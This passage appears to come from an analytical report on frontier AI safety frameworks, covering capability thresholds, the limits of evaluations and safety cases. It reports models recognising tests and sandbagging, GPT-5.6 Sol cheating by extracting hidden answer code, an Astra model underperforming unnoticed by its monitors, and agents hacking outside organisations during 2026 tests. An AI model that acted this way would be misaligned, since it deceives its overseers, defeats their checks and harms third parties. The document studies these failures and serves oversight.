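Even in a Tracked Category, a threshold can be set at the wrong level. The High level for cybersecurity requires a model to *automate* attacks or the discovery of flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that AI might make human hackers far more effective long before it can replace them. If a model let a gang of ten do the work of 200, the danger would be far greater, but the model might still fall below High. The post also finds the biological threshold unclear, because "novices" could mean one novice in 10,000 or all of them.

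The baseline matters too. If each new model helped a novice 10 per cent more than the previous one, no single step would look alarming, but after ten models the help would be 2.6 times as great. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by using a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. For self-improvement it compares with 2024, and thezvi asks why. He thinks the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to High against a 2021 baseline.

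*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* applies the same worry to whole standards. In 2020, people might have promised to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and the essay concludes that companies should act as if they had made the promise. That conclusion goes too far, because people may have learned that some of this behaviour is less dangerous than it sounded. But they may also just have got used to it, and a threshold written now will reflect whatever currently seems normal.

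### Risks that nobody can name or measure

Version 1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought of yet. OpenAI removed it in version 2 and will instead revise the framework when it learns of a new danger. Thezvi considers this a serious loss because the category was meant to prepare for such dangers before anyone had identified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the removal on the grounds that the category never made sense and OpenAI ignored it.

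A threshold for an unknown danger seems unworkable, because nobody could write the test for it. But a company can still prepare for surprises. As the Carnegie Endowment paper notes, many different threats call for similar protections. For example, good security for a model's weights would help against thieves even if they wanted the model for a purpose nobody had imagined.

OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure, which keeps its thresholds testable but may leave out a large risk because the tests for it are poor. Long-range autonomy and persuasion are harder to test than knowledge of chemistry. If OpenAI added them now, its framework would cover more of the danger, but the company might not be able to tell when a model had reached the new thresholds.

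## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been reached

Poor tests can make a threshold hard to recognise even for the abilities OpenAI tracks, because tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

### Ruling in and ruling out

If a model breaks into a well-defended test network by itself, one genuine success is enough to show that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. It may also succeed too rarely for a short test to catch. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a 78 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row, but an attacker who runs it 10,000 times can expect about 50 successes.

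*Elicitation* is testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. To measure a time horizon, METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives it tools, and fixes faults that have nothing to do with its ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. This takes at least a week or two, and the result is still only a lower bound. The same model may score higher a month later if somebody finds better tools for it.

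How much a failure should reassure people depends on the quality of the test. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability, and *s* the chance that the test would reveal it. If models without the ability never pass, then after a failure the chance that the model has it anyway is:

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p*, the chance that the system has the ability, is 30 per cent before the test. If the test would reveal the ability 90 per cent of the time and the system fails, the chance drops to about 4 per cent. If the test would reveal it half the time, the chance is still 18 per cent after a failure. If it would reveal it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance is 26 per cent, which is hardly better than not testing.

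Nobody knows *s*. To estimate it, testers would need models known to have the ability, and for a new and dangerous ability there may be none.

### When easy tests were enough

None of this mattered much while models were weak, because testers could use a *proxy*, an easier task that any model with the dangerous ability should also manage. A model that can't answer a textbook question about viruses can't guide a beginner through making a virus, so failing the proxy ruled out the dangerous ability, even with mediocre elicitation. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "until now, our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to release.

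As with Karnofsky's biology questions, though, the proxy can show only that a model lacks the dangerous capability, not that it has it. Once a model passes, the testers have to find a harder proxy that is closer to the thing they are worried about. Each harder test tends to cost more, and for a biological weapon the final test would be to make the weapon.

Thresholds that once looked remote are also now close enough to need ruling out. Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). In 2023 Anthropic left level 4 undefined because that level was "too far from present systems", according to a blog post on the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025). (A *system card* is a developer's report on the testing and safety of a new model, published with the model.) Two years later Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.5 had crossed either of two level 4 thresholds, one for weapons and one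 for AI research. It determined that the model had crossed neither, but added a caveat about what it could not rule out.

### Where the measures run out

METR's time horizons show how quickly a measure can become inadequate. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take an expert eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By 8 May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

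Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so each one accounts for 20 percentage points of the success rate. Running each task six times gives 30 results, but they provide much less information than 30 different tasks would, because a model often gets the same result each time it repeats a task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its two-hour horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third.

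The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR couldn't rule out any figure from zero to 60 per cent.

METR (2026) had more trouble when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put the 50 per cent time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is nearly six years of full-time work. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.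 METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

It isn't obvious whether cheating should count as a failure or a success. Counting every case as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting every case as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. For a cybersecurity threshold, the cheating might itself be evidence of ability, since getting at hidden source code takes some hacking skill. Because models can cheat, a success doesn't show that a model has the ability being tested until somebody has checked how the model achieved it.

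Longer tasks would help only for a while. If horizons double every four months, a set of tasks that is reliable up to 16 hours would have to be reliable up to 128 hours a year later. An expert paid by METR to attempt a 128-hour task would need more than three working weeks for each attempt.

Developers' own safety tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has dropped two of its tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in, for example, a web page to hijack a model) because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to tell the models apart.

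### Models that recognise a test

Even a hard test with many tasks can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

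*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether the exchange seemed to have emerged naturally. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones.

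The study also shows that scores can depend on elicitation. An earlier team had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, some scores rose by as much as 0.08, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. They found no way to know in advance which models the fixed questions would underrate.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study with the testing organisation Apollo Research, examined what models write in their reasoning when nobody asks them about tests. It followed o3 through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned that it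 might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI had not trained o3 on alignment tests during this period, so the habit seems to have been a by-product of the capabilities training.

The 20.6 per cent, which people often quote as a reason to distrust tests in general, comes from tests of how the model behaves, while capability thresholds depend on tests of what it can do. In the capability tests, the same kind of awareness stayed at zero throughout. "Metagaming", a broader term for reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the work, increased in both kinds of test. It is less worrying in a capability test, where aiming for a good grade gives a model reason to perform as well as it can.

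Results for later models are mixed. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. Anthropic found that a later model, Sonnet 5, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. But Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5.

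A drop like that might mean that the model is less aware of tests or only that it mentions them less. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that a model can be aware of tests much more often than it mentions them. Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 6.5 per cent of turns, the activity suggested awareness of a test that the model didn't mention, while the model mentioned a test in only 1.1 per cent. Anthropic also describes the test awareness of its later model, Mythos 5, as significant and "not always verbalized".

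The training method seems to matter as well as the model's ability. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* examined an open model with published versions from every stage of its training. The model's remarks about being tested were rare (about 1 per cent) in the first and longest stage, increased in the second, fell sharply in the third, and increased again in the last. Continuing the last stage for about three more weeks on the same data roughly doubled their frequency.

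It is less clear whether awareness of being tested changes what models do. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes two experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers removed passages about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such passages. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity corresponding to this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and found "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

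The effect is probably real but moderate, and it varies between models. It still causes practical problems. Hobbhahn says that tests now take much longer to build because his team has to make each one, including its mistakes, believable to the model. One OpenAI model did not accept that the successor described in a test was real, and the team had to change the whole scenario. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

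### Deliberate failure

For capability thresholds, the more direct danger is *sandbagging*, when a model does worse on a test than it could. In one test in OpenAI's metagaming study, the testers gave o3 a set of questions and let it learn that a score above a certain level would stop its release. The share of samples in which it deliberately underperformed rose from 1.7 per cent at the end of its capability training to 10.8 per cent at release. In this version, o3's awareness of the test grew over its capability training, but it didn't in a reversed version where a *low* score would stop the release.

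Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 similarly underperformed on purpose, to keep capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Both tests gave the model a reason to fail. A real capability test usually doesn't mention the consequences of a high score, but a model trained on text about frontier safety frameworks could infer them.

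Occasional sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) wouldn't hide much of a model's ability. A model that could answer 80 per cent of the questions but deliberately failed 10.8 per cent of them at random would still score about 71 per cent. One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, so a model would have to fail consistently to hide a dangerous one. The evidence so far doesn't show any model doing that of its own accord.

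The evidence suggests that models are becoming more able to underperform on tests without being noticed. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. It found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing when testers told it to try. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from such instructions, and that in its tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. A later correction to Astra's system card adds that the lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting.

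METR had said in June that it found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's record is cleaner, and its chain of thought is also less likely to contain incriminating information. Better behaviour would explain the cleaner record, but METR argues that ordinary tests before release can't show whether that is the reason, and that testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

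Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The second approach is sensible, but somebody has to choose the limit because the test results don't provide it.

### Treating a threshold as reached

The main reply to all these problems is to treat a threshold as reached whenever developers can't rule it out, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections on this basis, and in July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. The three companies' measures included better security against theft, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring, according to Bengio and colleagues.

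The precautionary rule reverses the burden of proof. Under the original rule, a company could test carelessly, find nothing and release the model without further protection. With the burden reversed, a careless test rules nothing out, so the company has a reason to test well. A model that fails a test suspiciously doesn't get weaker safeguards either, provided the company treats the failure as inconclusive.

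One drawback of extra safeguards is false alarms. If people ask a model five million legitimate biology questions a week and the safeguards wrongly block one in 500, 10,000 questions a week go unanswered, including some from people working on vaccines. That seems acceptable if there is a serious chance that the model could help somebody start an epidemic, but not if the chance is tiny.

A false alarm does much more harm to a company at OpenAI's Critical level, where it could mean halting development. A company can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms at the High level, but at Critical they would make it fall behind its rivals, so it will be tempted to demand less evidence before ruling Critical out. This became a practical concern in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity.

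"Cannot rule out" also sets no probability below which an ability counts as ruled out. In the earlier example, a model that failed the test still had a 4 per cent chance of having the ability if the test was good, and an 18 per cent chance if it was mediocre. Someone has to decide whether either figure is low enough. If tests keep getting less informative, a strict company will eventually be unable to rule out any dangerous ability in any new model. The threshold will then no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the company might as well require the same safeguards for all of them. That may be right for cheap safeguards, but no company could halt development for every model.

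In practice, evaluators rely on judgement when tests don't settle the question. After setting aside its three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of its competitors. This inference was reasonable, since a model would normally have to be far ahead to automate AI research completely, and such a jump would probably show up elsewhere. But a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it, and the other scores came from OpenAI.

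Judgement is also harder for outsiders to check than a score. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

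## Whether safeguards can be specified before the system exists

Even when a test clearly shows that a model has reached a threshold, the developer needs safeguards that lower the risk enough. The people who write the standard have to describe those safeguards before anyone has built the model.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1905 could have written sensible rules about traffic jams and exhaust fumes, and by 1965 whole cities had grown up around the car.

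A developer that writes its standard early avoids acting too late, but has to act while it knows little. A detailed rule may fit the wrong system. Suppose a company had promised in 2024 to run every risky test in a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from everything else. Its staff could easily have checked whether they kept that promise. But after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

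OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This wording is vague enough to fit any future system, but it doesn't help people decide whether a model is safe to release, because those who disagree about that will also disagree about whether its safeguards are sufficient.

Some safeguards are easier to specify early than others. Protecting a model from theft takes much the same measures whatever the model can do, which may be why Google DeepMind recommends security levels in advance but leaves most other safeguards unspecified.

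### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI favours *iterative deployment*, in which a developer releases a new model to a few people, studies and fixes what goes wrong, and then releases it to more. The developer doesn't have to foresee every failure, because it can learn about failures from early use, while few people depend on the model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where the company successfully added safeguards after some employees had begun using a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks and started monitoring whole sequences of actions. It also gave users a better view of what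 the model was doing and more control over it, then restored limited access.

A small trial can reveal a rare failure before a model is released to the public. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 uses, and 50 employees each use it 20 times a day, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them will see the failure within 30 days. On average, the group would see it about three times. If the developer instead released the model to the public immediately, and people used it ten million times a day, it would fail about 1,000 times on the first day.

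The trial is much less useful for finding rare failures. If the model fails once in 100 million uses, the same 30-day trial has only a 0.03 per cent chance of revealing the failure, and the public will probably encounter it within a few weeks of release. Discovering a failure after release is tolerable if it causes a lost file, but not if it causes an epidemic.

A small trial also limits harm only when the harm depends on the number of users, as it does with bad medical advice. If a model copies itself onto outside computers, one escape may be enough to cause serious harm, however small the trial. Trials also reveal little about malicious users, because a careful developer gives early access to people it trusts.

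Even a trial inside the company may be risky. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thought it plausible that agents inside these companies had the ability and a reason to set up a small *rogue deployment*, in which agents run on their own without anyone knowing.

Gradual release also requires people to keep monitoring the system. Thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to push companies to remove people from the process once they no longer contribute to it. So gradual release seems well suited to failures that are frequent, visible and repairable. If the first failure could be severe, the developer has to work out what protection is needed and put it in place before the trial starts.

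### Fixing the risk instead of the safeguards

Another approach is to specify the result that safeguards must achieve and leave the choice of safeguards open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls for each developer to state its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. For example, a developer might accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its models help someone carry out an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It could then choose whichever safeguards meet that limit for the model it has built.

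To apply a tolerance, the developer needs two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* measures the danger indirectly, for example by the model's score on a test of laboratory skills. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of dangerous requests that filters stop. If the model's score reaches a set level, the filters must stop at least a set share of dangerous requests. The developer must also model the risk to show that stopping this share would keep it within the tolerance.

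The modelling is the hard part. If 20 people a year seriously tried to use the model for such an attack, and each had a one in 100 chance of success without safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.2 a year. Safeguards would have to stop 99.95 per cent of attempts to reduce that to one in 10,000.

But nobody knows either number. If there could be 2 to 200 attempts a year, each with a chance of success between one in 1,000 and one in ten, the safeguards might have to stop anywhere from 95 to 99.9995 per cent of attempts. A company could justify very different safeguards by choosing its assumptions. The developer probably knows the model best, but it benefits from a low estimate. A government may know more about the attackers but less about the model.

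A stated risk tolerance is useful even when estimates of the risk are poor. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily tell what that level is. If the developer publishes a figure and later raises it, everyone can see that the standard has weakened.

Stelling and colleagues, from the organisation SaferAI, also graded twelve companies' frameworks. They gave each framework a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria, which covered how the company would identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. They calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice in the industry on every criterion.

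| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. They often set thresholds using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. They typically addressed the danger of losing control of an AI system by describing research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

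These scores are harsh in some ways. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. One of the graders had helped propose this way of adapting the criteria to AI. The study also graded what companies had written rather than what they did, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

The peer ceiling is lowest for analysing risks, where ignorance about future systems may be a good excuse. It is highest for governance, but the median there is only 20 per cent, even though a company can write down who can stop its next model's release without knowing what the model will be able to do.

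### How a safety case works

A safety case is a developer's argument that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Google DeepMind already requires one for models at its critical levels. A standard can require the developer to convince a reviewer that the safeguards are good enough before releasing the system, without listing those safeguards in advance. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

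The accounting agent that pays invoices can serve as a small example:

1. *Claim.* In this accounts office, wrong payments by the agent will not cost the company more than $20,000 before somebody notices.
2. *Argument.* The bank limits the agent's payments to $2,000 a day, and an accountant checks them every seven days. The agent can therefore lose at most $14,000 between checks.
3. *Evidence.* The bank has confirmed the limit. Testers tried 500 times to exceed it and failed each time. Records show that an accountant did the check every week last year.
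4. *Doubts.* The accountant compares the payments with a ledger that the agent can edit. If the agent recorded wrong payments as correct, the losses could continue for a year and reach $730,000.

The company could address the doubt by having the accountant use the bank's own statements, which the agent can't change. Otherwise, all the evidence could be true and the claim still false. A safety case therefore needs an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, and someone who tries hard to find gaps in that argument.

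The example is a *control* argument, meaning that the safeguards should prevent the harm even if the agent is capable of causing it. Stelling and colleagues list two other common types: *inability* arguments, that the model can't cause the harm, and *alignment* arguments, that it is unlikely to try. As models become more capable, many inability arguments will no longer be true, and developers will have to rely more on control and alignment, which are probably harder to demonstrate.

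Safety cases avoid part of Collingridge's dilemma because nobody has to choose the 2028 model's safeguards in 2026. But they require a good reviewer, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to write a persuasive case for it. Feakins and colleagues report an objection from the researcher Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

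### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work in York on safety engineering and law, support using safety cases for AI. But they think AI researchers have adopted the term and left out much of the practice.

In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start developing a system, and revise it until the system goes out of use. Frontier AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases that a developer makes once the model is finished. The argument is then roughly that the model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers do run tests, such as what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but to show that a plane is safe they also rely on the decisions they made throughout its design.

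A developer might change an AI model's training to limit what the model learns about weapons. Before developing a new design, the developer might also consider whether people will still be able to follow the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues think the safety case should also cover the company's organisation. They criticise earlier work for implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for systems with low capability, since a very capable and opaque system may need a careful organisation even more.

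They also find faults in how people construct the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence alone, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate how much weight a wing will bear before anyone builds it, but nobody can calculate from a training plan how a model will behave. AI developers therefore have to depend more on tests, which become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. This means a safety case that consists mostly of test results will get weaker as the model gets more dangerous. Feakins and colleagues seem right that developers should start earlier.

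### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's risk reports are an example of this kind of reasoning, although they aren't quite safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". It is called a risk report because it estimates the risk rather than arguing that the risk is below a level fixed in advance.

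The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument about misalignment claim by claim. Anthropic considers eight ways in which a model might deliberately contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit, or copying itself out of the company. It separates misalignment that it knows about from misalignment that it doesn't. The unknown kind may be *pervasive*, appearing in a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in some. For each kind:

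risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of harm not prevented

Anthropic's main claims are:

- Its models probably don't have strong *covert capabilities*, so they would struggle to plan or act against the company without leaving signs.
- The misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
- Severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely, because it would probably have noticed.
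- The expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
- It would probably prevent most of the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
- Its eight pathways cover the danger well enough.

Anthropic admits that it may be wrong about covert capabilities, and that if it is, many of its other claims would fail. The argument covers only existing models and leaves out harm from honest mistakes, such as careless code. Anthropic thinks the argument itself supports a "very low" risk, but raised its rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that recent cybersecurity incidents prompted the change. An outsider can't tell from either phrase alone whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 100,000.

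Part of the argument is that a model would have to try or think about something harmful many times, so Anthropic would catch it at least once. If monitoring catches 20 per cent of attempts and a model makes 20 of them, the chance of catching at least one is about 99 per cent. This holds only if each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. If the model makes all 20 attempts on a system that nobody monitors, the chance is zero.

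Thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, because it had recently failed to notice something similar. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap, which lasted eleven months and which Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report. During that time, any argument that assumed the filters covered all uses of the models would have been wrong, however good its logic.

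Thezvi also objects to the list of eight pathways. A company that has prepared for eight dangers it thought of has learned little about how it would handle a ninth. This is Collingridge's problem again, since Anthropic can argue about dangers nobody has seen only by discussing the ones it can describe. Still, thezvi agrees with several of the main claims about present models and thinks better of Anthropic for publishing so much. This also lets outsiders find the weak points, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had published only the word "low".

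Outside review is still limited. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the trust did not request one for the August report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent review is compulsory if both the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. METR did review the February report's section on automated research, and Anthropic gave it evidence that the public can't see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, this included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and five passages missing from the public version.

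### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI moved closer to what Feakins and colleagues want. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and how to investigate cases of misalignment. Developers would have to make their safety argument while they could still change the model, rather than when it was ready to release.

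OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks the proposal would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried out all of it, but isn't sure it would be enough. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as one of its processes.

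It remains unclear how good a safety case has to be. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wants international standards to define high-quality evidence and set a minimum level of rigour for safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later plan under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed level. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not set the level or decided how a developer would pass.

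If nobody settles these things in advance, the reviewer will have the same difficulty as someone trying to apply the words "sufficiently minimize". But people can agree on some requirements before they know what the next model will do. For example, they could require the developer to test its monitoring with deliberate attempts to evade it, show the failures to an outside reviewer, and list the assumptions that would invalidate the whole argument if they were wrong.

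## What "before introduction" means when risk begins in training

Requirements like these also need a deadline. According to the argument for readiness, protection should be in place before anyone introduces the system. But a developer introduces a model in stages over many months, not on a single day, and the model may be able to do harm long before the public hears of it.

### Four moments

The first stage, *training*, usually starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Reinforcement learning follows, and the model may already run programs and open web pages during it, because the developer rewards it for tasks that require them. In *testing*, the developer's staff or an outside firm measure what the model can do, for example by asking it to break into a practice network. *Internal deployment* begins when employees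 use the model for their own work, and *public release* when customers can use it. The order isn't strict, since testers often try unfinished versions and a developer may keep training a model after releasing it.

A standard that takes effect at public release comes in time for harm that needs outside users. A terrorist who wants advice on growing a pathogen, for example, can't question a model before release unless he steals it. But a system that acts by itself needs only a task and a connection, so it can cause harm before release. If a developer tests 1,000 unreleased agents overnight, each agent takes 500 actions, and one action in a million goes badly wrong, there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one bad failure by morning.

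Holding back a release reduces misuse but may prolong the time a model spends inside the company. An introductory note to Littlejohn's *Society Is Not Software* cites an Axios report that many employees no longer think it would be safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. If the companies agree, those models will stay internal for longer, where release standards don't apply.

### What happened during tests in 2026

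Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which draws on the Associated Press, gives the dates:

| Developer | Disclosed | Stage | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Testing | Intrusion into the data-processing systems of Hugging Face |
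| Anthropic | 30 July | Testing | Intrusions at three organisations, which Anthropic didn't name |
| Meta | 5 August | Testing, by the security firm Irregular | Intrusion at one company |
| Google | 18 September | Testing, in May | Intrusions at three companies |

Ordinary human error partly explains what happened. The tests were about hacking, and in Meta's case a wrong setting gave the model access to the internet. The Hugging Face case is more worrying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to compromise the system evaluating them (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has since documented more unauthorised online actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

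Break-ins at perhaps eight organisations are weak evidence that a test could end in catastrophe, but much better evidence that an AI system can cause harm before it is introduced, because they harmed outsiders and involved no customers.

AI systems can also reach outside systems during training. According to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task in one of the incidents that TechCrunch connects with a pause at OpenAI in September.

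Outsiders also have more trouble noticing harm at these stages. A faulty public model has millions of users who might complain, but Google disclosed its May intrusions only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Even victims who notice may not know whom to blame. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website in September, the research lab Transluce found that their tactics matched those of OpenAI's agents, but it would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

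### Which rules reach inside the company

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left a gap during testing. Below the Critical level, its safeguards took effect only when a model was released or, for hacking ability, when it was used internally at large scale. Testing a model doesn't involve releasing it and probably doesn't count as large-scale use.

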